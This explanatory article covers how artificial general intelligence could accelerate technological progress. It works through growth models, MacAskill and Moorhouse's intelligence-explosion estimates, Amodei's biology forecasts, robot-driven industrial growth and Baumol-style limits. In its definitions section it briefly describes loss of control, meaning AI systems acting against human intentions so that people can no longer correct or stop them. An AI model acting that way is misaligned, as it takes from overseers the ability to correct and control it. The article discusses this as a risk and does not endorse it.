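# How artificial general intelligence could change the pace of technological progress, and the outcomes that could follow

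## Technological progress, its measurement and artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including research, at least as well as people can. New technology comes out of research, so many economists, philosophers and AI researchers expect AGI to speed up technological progress, some of them far beyond any rate on record. Others expect slow experiments, construction and institutional habits to keep the change modest. People who agree about the speed still disagree about whether it would be welcome, which depends on whether the systems do what people want and how people use them. Most of these disputes draw on the same few definitions and one equation from the economics of growth.

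### What the terms mean

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could take over almost any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and adds that people now often use the term loosely for various kinds of highly capable AI.

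Definitions of AGI still differ in how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its scale, in results now more than a year old, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory an especially weak spot. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" has no single threshold. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the scheme, it grades performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and treats generality and autonomy as separate dimensions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI on ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that beat the median adult on all ten would be remarkable but might still be poor at chemistry. A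 small, highly trained minority produces most new technology, so when the question is the pace of progress, AI should be compared with those people rather than with the average adult.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives nearly the same definition.

Neither term covers what a system will do with its abilities. Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Safe deployment depends on the people in charge, who must use tests, limits and oversight to keep harm from errors, misuse or loss of control low. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions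 and people can no longer correct or stop them. A system can be aligned without being safely deployed, or the reverse. For example, an aligned system may help a user commit fraud if its developers set no limits, while a badly aligned one may do little damage as long as it has no access to anything important.

### Capability, technology and the economy

AI capability is what AI systems can do, usually measured by test scores. Technological progress is growth in the stock of useful ideas, such as better chips, seeds and drugs, or better ways to run a warehouse. Economists usually infer it from growth in total factor productivity, the part of the rise in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain. Economic growth is the rise in output itself, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), in total or per person.

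Technological capability and economic growth can rise at very different speeds. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) observes that each person's desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post, takes from Jones's essay the expectation that capability will keep rising very rapidly while total growth rises only modestly in the medium term. But Jones also thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth rates will eventually accelerate, so this expectation is about timing more than about how much growth could eventually rise.

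An economy can grow without new technology by adding workers and machines, and a new technology can leave GDP almost unchanged if few people use it. A high AI test score is therefore weak evidence about the economy, and it is hard to judge what AI can do from flat GDP growth.

### Growth arithmetic

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the level.

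| Growth per year | Time to double | Level after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.16 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.08 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.18 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 41% | 2 years | 181 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

The 41% row is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. (Economists often quote it as 35%, because they compound continuously instead of once a year.)

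Every row of the table shows exponential growth, meaning the rate stays constant and each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth at a steady 2% is also exponential, so exponential growth is not necessarily fast.

The kind of explosive growth that matters for AGI usually involves a rising growth rate. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and the rate doubles every five years, to 4%, then 8%, and so on. After ten years, the level is 1.34 times its starting value, compared with 1.22 times under constant 2% growth, a gap that one good decade could explain. After 30 years, it is about 197 times its starting value, compared with 1.81 times under constant growth.

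In a more extreme case, the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before (for example, 35 years, then 17.5, then 8.75). These times add up to 70 years, so in the model the quantity becomes infinite at year 70, a point mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He argues that something outside the model will take over first, and that the curve may then flatten into an S shape. The model could still fit a large part of the growth before then.

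### The historical record

Growth has accelerated over the long run. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Ord cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size, the pattern that leads to a singularity. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, suggests that this happens because a larger economy has more capacity to innovate, and so can potentially double faster.

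How well the pattern fits is disputed. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman reads the paper as testing and rejecting strict proportionality between growth rate and size. He replies that strict proportionality is not needed, because if the growth rate rises with size at all, even less than proportionally, projecting the trend forward still ends in a singularity.

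The acceleration in population and economic growth has stopped. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and jokingly projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year. Economic growth also fell well behind its accelerating trend during the twentieth century, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, and over the last 50 years the acceleration reversed. One possible explanation is that more people had more ideas, which in turn supported more people, until richer societies began having fewer children. AI Impacts adds that machine intelligence might change this if it can substitute for human labour.

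Recent growth has been steadier. US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones. US output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. At the later rate, output per hour doubles in 44 years, compared with 30 years at the earlier rate.

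Keeping growth even this steady has required many more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, which they measure as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at going wages. For computer chips, they treat the growth rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, with density doubling about every two years. Over the same period, the research effort of chip and equipment makers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Their most conservative count of the spending gives a factor of 8. The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also reports the 18-fold figure.

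They found much the same in almost every area they studied. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But cancer research had become more productive until the mid-1980s, and research productivity for cotton rose by one of their two measures.

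Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, objects to the word "harder" in its title. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times the original density. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues largely grant the point. They count an idea as a proportional improvement and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. People usually judge living standards in proportional terms too, so the finding matters for growth whichever word is used.

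### The idea production function

Economists put all this into a formula called an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to research effort and to the level of technology already reached:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, for example chip density or total factor productivity. S is research effort, the total research-relevant thinking done by people and AI, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The constant c sets the scale.

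The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 1.68 times as many ideas, because some of them chase the same results or hinder each other. There is no consensus on its value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results, but with 0.75 they still find that research productivity halves every 17 years.

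The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls "fishing out". The larger it is, the more each advance reduces what the same effort achieves next. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for chips, which means that each doubling of density lowers research productivity by about 13%. For the US economy as a whole they estimate 3.4, which means that each doubling of technology lowers it by about 90%. Research productivity in chips has still fallen fast, because chip research expanded faster than research elsewhere and chip density doubled many more times than technology in the wider economy.

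The steady growth rate follows in a few steps. When one multiplies quantities, their growth rates add, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of whatever it sits on. So the right-hand side of the formula grows at λ times the growth rate of S, minus β times the growth rate of A. If technology grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side does not change, so the right-hand side cannot change either, and the two terms must cancel:

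growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) ÷ β

For chips, with λ at 1, this gives 6.8% ÷ 0.2 = 34% a year, close to the measured 35%. The match is not an independent test, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β from the same trends. For the whole economy, research effort growing at 4.3% a year gives about 1.3% a year.

A single jump in research effort, however large, raises growth only for a while. With the economy-wide numbers, a tenfold jump eventually leaves the level of technology about twice as high as it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. Growth rises permanently only if research effort keeps growing at a faster rate than before. If research effort grew by 43% a year instead of 4.3%, technology would eventually grow by about 13% a year instead of 1.3%, though growth can take a long time to settle at the rate the formula gives. The number of human researchers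 cannot grow by 43% a year for long, but AI research effort might, for as long as companies can keep adding chips and improving software.

### Kurzweil and Good

Two older ideas lie behind much of the present debate. One is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that progress accelerates by itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, and that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, more money goes into improving it. In his account, each method eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing. He finds that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

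Kurzweil concluded from patterns like these that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This total is correct if the first decade counts for 20 years of progress and each of the next nine counts for twice as much as the one before.

The main objection is that the wider record shows no such acceleration. A rate that doubled every decade would by now be more than five times what it was in 2001, yet US productivity has grown more slowly since 2007 than it did before. The findings of Bloom and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Researchers work with ever better tools, but keeping growth from falling has still required more and more of them. Kurzweil could answer that productivity statistics are the wrong measure, since the law concerns the rate of "paradigm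 shifts", or fundamental changes of method. But deciding which changes are large enough to count takes judgement, which makes the law hard to test outside fields like computing that have a clear measure.

The mathematician I. J. Good made a narrower argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. As Ord points out, the argument assumes that each system can build a more capable successor. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (the passage is reproduced on the website organism.earth). That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date. Good also wrote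 that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge later added that people could not foresee what would come after such a machine.

Good's argument amounts to letting S depend on A in the idea production function. As long as people do the research, S grows only as fast as budgets and the supply of trained people allow. Once AI does the research, better AI increases S because the same computers do more useful work, and that extra effort goes into improving AI again. Duplicated work and fishing out still counteract this feedback loop. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger, and economists summarise the balance as r, the returns to research effort.

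## The case that a century of progress could fit into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make one of the most detailed arguments for a very large speed-up. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress, measured at the pace of the last hundred years, in less than a decade. They count scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as part of that progress. They call the result a technology explosion, meaning a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields.

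To show the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening by 1935. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The compression matters because people would not also think and negotiate ten times as fast. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which history keeps its real dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude that people would find it much harder to make good decisions, but not that fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

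### How fast research effort would grow

The argument starts from the claim that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and slowing population growth will eventually hold it back. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. In early 2025, they estimated that this number was growing at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold, so companies could run 25 times as many copies each year.

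They consider 25 a low figure. A company can also use its gains to run smarter models instead of more copies, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Improvements made after a model's initial training might add another factor of three.

While AI does only a small share of research, its growth hardly affects the total. If human effort is 100 units when AI effort matches it, then a year earlier AI effort was about 4 units and the total about 100. The total is 200 at parity and about 2,600 a year later. From then on, total research effort grows at nearly the same rate as AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. By parity they mean that AI can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. If AI could do only most of it, the tasks left to humans might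 limit research overall.

They give two scenarios for the decade after parity:

| Source of growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | no growth | 2-fold a year |
| More efficient algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
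| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million-fold (10^7) | about 100 trillion-fold (10^14) |

In the conservative case, a shortage of electric power has already stopped training runs from growing by the time of parity, and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. In the aggressive case, parity comes early and the feedback loop does occur. (One passage of the paper puts the lower case at ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in its own table multiply to ten million.)

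Even with 5-fold growth a year, a starting population of 100,000 human-level AI researchers would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in about three years, and all eight billion people in about seven.

The conservative case requires algorithms to become 10,000 times more efficient after parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so the improvement would still leave models about ten times less efficient than the brain. They doubt that the brain's efficiency is the upper limit, because biological neurons cannot use some methods available to software, and people see far less data in a lifetime than would be ideal for an efficient learner of the brain's size. There must still be some limit, which simple growth formulas leave out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation,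 adds explicit limits for both hardware and software, partly because many standard algorithms are already as fast as theory allows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the length of machine-learning task AI could complete would double every seven months, but measurements since early 2025 show faster doubling. This suggests an earlier date for parity, but it is little evidence of how fast effort would grow afterwards. But in the web version of their paper, they also caution that larger initial training runs seemed to be yielding less than before, with more of the gains coming from later training in reasoning.

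The tenfold efficiency gain is the weakest of the inputs. The main evidence for it is falling prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a model with a better score on one broad test cost about $0.04. Part of this fall came from cheaper chips, which the growth in computing power already includes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical argument, in which doubling effective training (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) halves the cost of running a model. But they write in a footnote that halving the cost takes four times as much effective training. If the footnote is right, running costs would fall only about threefold a year and AI research effort would grow 8-fold instead of 25-fold, which is still faster than in the conservative case.

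### How much effort a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to increase by a factor of 600 or more over those ten years.

The calculation assumes that λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is 0.75 and that human research effort ordinarily grows by 4% a year. It then assumes that research effort jumps 21.5-fold overnight. Since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10, technology immediately grows ten times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so to sustain that pace, research effort has to grow at ten times its usual rate, taken to be 40% a year. Over ten years, this growth multiplies effort by 29, which combines with the initial 21.5-fold jump to give a total increase of about 620-fold.

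The paper's calculation contains a small compounding error. Ten years at ten times the usual growth rate should raise effort as much as an ordinary century does, which is about 55-fold when 4% growth compounds continuously. The paper's factor of 29 comes from compounding 40% once a year. Using 55 instead gives an answer of nearly 1,200.

Assuming an overnight jump in effort also makes the task look easier than it is. If effort climbs gradually, the early years contribute little, so effort has to end up higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and calculate that effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade.

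One can check this by integrating the formula. Rearranged, it says that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to S^λ, so the progress made in any period depends on S^λ added up over that period. Suppose research effort has long grown at 4% a year and then grows at a new rate m for ten years. Over those ten years, A^β is multiplied by

1 + (0.04 ÷ m) × (e^(10λm) − 1)

Over an ordinary century it is multiplied by e^(4λ). Setting the two equal gives the value of m that fits a century into a decade. The exponent β, which represents ideas getting harder to find, does not affect the answer, because it determines how much technology a normal century brings and the fast decade has to bring the same amount.

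| λ | Rise in effort needed over ten years | Same, per year | Progress in the conservative case (5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | about 32 million-fold | 5.6-fold | 86 years |

With the paper's own value of λ, research effort would have to grow about 2,700-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. Doubling it every year for ten years would give only 81 years of progress. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, because research effort grows ten million-fold in the conservative case. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this would bring more than 300 years of progress, and the integration gives about 280.

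Years of progress grow roughly with the logarithm of research effort. The aggressive case ends with ten million times as much effort as the conservative case, but with λ at 0.75 it produces about 660 years of progress, little more than twice the conservative figure. Large errors in estimating the growth of AI effort therefore weaken the argument only moderately.

A mistake about λ could matter more, because the conservative case no longer produces a century of progress in a decade if λ is below about 0.27. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Charles Jones and John Williams that puts λ above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute around half of the apparent duplication to a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI model would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. But copies of one model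 might think too much alike and pursue the same ideas.

The size of the extrapolation matters more than any particular estimate of λ. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and a formula that fits that range may not hold for a ten million-fold increase. In a footnote that credits the point to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They note that this is somewhat more than ten times the normal rate, but that with ideas also getting harder to find, the case "no longer seems clear".

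The case for a century of progress in a decade is weaker than the 19.6% growth rate implies, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If research effort grows 5-fold a year, growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which gives roughly 70 years of progress even if ideas do not get harder to find.

### Experiments and equipment

All these figures cover only the thinking involved in research. Researchers also need laboratories, pilot plants and people to handle materials, and they often have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these constraints would slow progress, and that adding more thinking helps less and less if the amount of equipment stays fixed, but they still expect a century of progress in a decade.

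One argument is that abundant AI thinking would let researchers learn more from the same equipment. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. AI could also re-examine old data and, in fields such as materials science, replace some experiments with simulations. People who no longer had to do the thinking could do laboratory work under AI direction until robots took over. AI systems could also do things no person can, such as train for the equivalent of a million years in a branch of mathematics that is five years old, or master many fields at once and apply ideas from one to another.

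US statistics show that about 70% of research spending goes to labour, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in the formula and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. To be safe, they raise their estimate of the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

That margin is too small if the stock of equipment does not grow at all during the decade. By the same integration, thinking must then rise about 80,000-fold with λ at 0.75, and about two million-fold with λ at 0.5. Both are still below the ten million-fold of the conservative case. So the conclusion holds even with a fixed stock of equipment, provided that thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit, as the formula assumes. That is a strong assumption, and economists who expect the slowest tasks to limit growth dispute it. For example, no amount of thought can show what a drug does to people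 over ten years if nobody has taken it for that long, unless some other measurement can replace the wait.

Their remaining reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all.

Whether fast progress in some fields can add up to a century of overall progress in a decade depends on how people spend their money. Suppose half their spending goes to goods improved by the fast fields and half to goods improved by the slow ones. Normal progress is about 1.25% a year, so a tenfold speed-up means an average of 12.5%. If the slow half stands still, the fast half has to improve by 25% a year, and after ten years its goods take about a twelfth as much work to make. If people buy enough more of those goods to keep them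 at half of all spending, overall productivity rises 3.5-fold, the same as in an ordinary century.

But people may want the two kinds of goods in fixed proportions, like a car and its driver. Almost all the work then shifts to the slow half, and overall productivity rises only about 1.85-fold, which amounts to 49 years of normal progress. However fast the fast half improved, overall productivity could never more than double, which would amount to 55 years. Real demand usually lies between these extremes. Enormous gains in productivity have left farming with less than 1% of US GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that one cannot simply average the rates, because a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive.

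The reply works better for their own purpose of preparing society for new technologies that force difficult decisions, because a new weapon or method of surveillance matters however small its share of GDP. But they derive the effort required from a formula fitted to productivity across the whole economy, then defend the result with an average over fields of research. A century of progress averaged over research fields could arrive without a century of productivity growth, and living standards depend mainly on productivity.

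### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also estimates about a tenfold speed-up, but he bases it on a close look at biology alone. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". MacAskill and Moorhouse count drug development among the slower fields, so if Amodei is right about biology, the case for a century of progress in a decade depends much less on averaging fast fields with slow ones.

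Amodei counts the decade from the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about the risks, keeps the same definition.

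He then asks how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and lists five things that limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
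- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. An aligned AI would respect many of these.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects these limits, except for physical laws, to loosen over time as AI gradually finds ways around many of them. For example, AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger accelerator.

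His argument for a tenfold speed-up in biology begins with a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many began as small projects that few people took seriously, so he doubts money was the main constraint. Most do not depend on one another, which means many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

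Amodei also thinks many such discoveries could have come years earlier. He points out that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This example is less clear than he suggests, because biologists did not show experimentally that CRISPR was part of a bacterial immune system until 2007, and before then they would have had little reason to think of it as a tool. Missed connections are also much easier to see in hindsight.

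A hundredfold speedup, or a century of progress in one year, would require too many experiments and new instruments to work the first time. Amodei thinks each line of research has a minimum delay but many lines can run in parallel, so he is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years than to 100 years of progress in one. He expects clinical trials to become less of an obstacle, because they are slow mostly when a drug barely works and detecting its benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Trials lasting about a year per drug would fit his timetable if many ran at once.

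His predictions for the five to ten years after powerful AI include:

- reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and of most genetic disease
- much better treatments for heart disease, diabetes and most other illnesses
- cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

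Amodei says that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Some items go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a century, and the 95% cut on his list would take almost 150 years at that rate. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but admits that most of the gain came from preventing early deaths rather than slowing ageing. He also says that nobody could confirm a longer lifespan within five to ten years, since people would first have to live that long.

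Others might think a tenfold speedup is too low an estimate. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than many people assume, because factors other than intelligence will by then limit progress. His argument would be weaker if far more capable systems could get around limits that a country of geniuses could not. He also suggests that his pace is near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to want progress to be no more than ten times faster, but it doesn't show that progress will stay within that limit. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. This supports his forecasts of AI capability, but not yet his forecasts for biology.

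### Robots that build robots

Better technology alone does not produce more steel, houses or power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once robots and factories can build more robots and factories.

Labour currently limits how fast production can grow. A second excavator is of little use to a builder with one driver, so the return on extra machines falls unless the number of workers rises too. Robots that could drive, repair and build the machines would remove this limit. A mine, a power station and a factory could then supply the materials, energy and robots to build and run another of each.

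General-purpose robots are not yet good enough, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person. They see control as a software problem that better AI would solve, and expect costs to fall with mass production. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number made. If humanoid robots followed the same curve, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 once the world had made 100,000 times as many as it has so far. People would have to build the first generations of robots, so growth would start gradually.

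How quickly production could then double depends mainly on how long the industrial base takes to build a copy of itself and on how much of its output goes into expansion:

doubling time = construction time × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + share reinvested)

New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. If construction takes two years and owners reinvest 75% of output, production doubles every 2.5 years. If they reinvested only 25%, it would double about every six years. Wear and tear would make both doubling times longer. If these conditions stay fixed, production grows exponentially at a constant rate, which rises only if better technology shortens construction or lets each factory produce more.

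MacAskill and Moorhouse base a second estimate on costs and wages. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might do the work of five people earning $50,000 each. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots could double about twice a year if owners reinvested everything. That rate would hold only for the first robots, because as robots multiply, they would compete with one another and the price of their work would fall well below a human wage. They would also need tools, materials and buildings, which take time to make.

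The same problem affects the quickest construction times. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, but it could buy steel, machine tools and electricity from an existing industrial economy. An economy that doubles as a whole has to double those suppliers too, and the slowest one without a substitute limits how fast it can do so. Much faster doubling is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But an industrial economy also needs mining and planning permission, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the comparison only as a hint of how high peak growth might go.

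Natural resources leave room for many doublings. Human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a hundredfold increase would need only about 1% of that sunlight. At 2.5 years per doubling, the increase would take about 17 years. Copper could run short sooner. Solar plants on that scale would need an estimated 20 billion tonnes, three times all known and estimated deposits. But better mining could extract copper from poorer rock, and engineers might find substitutes.

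An industrial explosion could also ease the shortage of research equipment. If the stock of equipment doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in a decade. But this growth couldn't start until robots were good enough, and most of it would come in the later years, so laboratories would have to work with roughly their existing equipment early in the decade.

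## The case that the slowest tasks would limit growth

Some economists expect AI to become extremely capable but doubt that it would make the economy grow much faster. Their reasoning goes back to the American economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did when it was written. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to work whose productivity has hardly improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

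Sectors that improve quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of lighting. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the price had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, so lighting is now a tiny part of the economy, and further improvements add almost nothing to growth.

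*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, growth can settle at a steady rate even as AI takes over nearly every task. Automating more tasks raises the share of spending that goes to automated tasks, but those tasks also get cheaper, which lowers their share. Under some conditions, the two effects balance. The paper also finds that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. Charles Jones now calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

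### The weak-link formula

A weak link matters less when people can easily use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so the cheaper task's share of spending shrinks.

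The formula for total output, compared with a starting value of 1, is

total output = (s₁ × x₁^(−k) + s₂ × x₂^(−k) + …)^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

Each s is a task's share of spending at the start, and each x is how much of that task gets done compared with the start. With σ at 0.5, k is 1 and the formula becomes simple. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks by weight, and people go on doing the other 10% exactly as before:

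total output = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ x + 0.1)

If AI doubles output on its 90% of the tasks, the total rises 1.8-fold. A tenfold increase raises it 5.3-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it 9.2-fold. Even unlimited output on those tasks raises the total only tenfold, because the first term disappears and leaves 1 ÷ 0.1.

This result assumes that the people AI replaces do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would get ten times as much labour and the ceiling would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. The elasticity matters even more:

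| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling with 10% of tasks left | Same, if all workers move to those tasks | Ceiling with 1% of tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | no gain | 10-fold | no gain |
| 0.25 | 2.2-fold | 22-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, so the data do not show which row is right. The common choice of 0.5 comes from one estimate across three broad groups of occupations.

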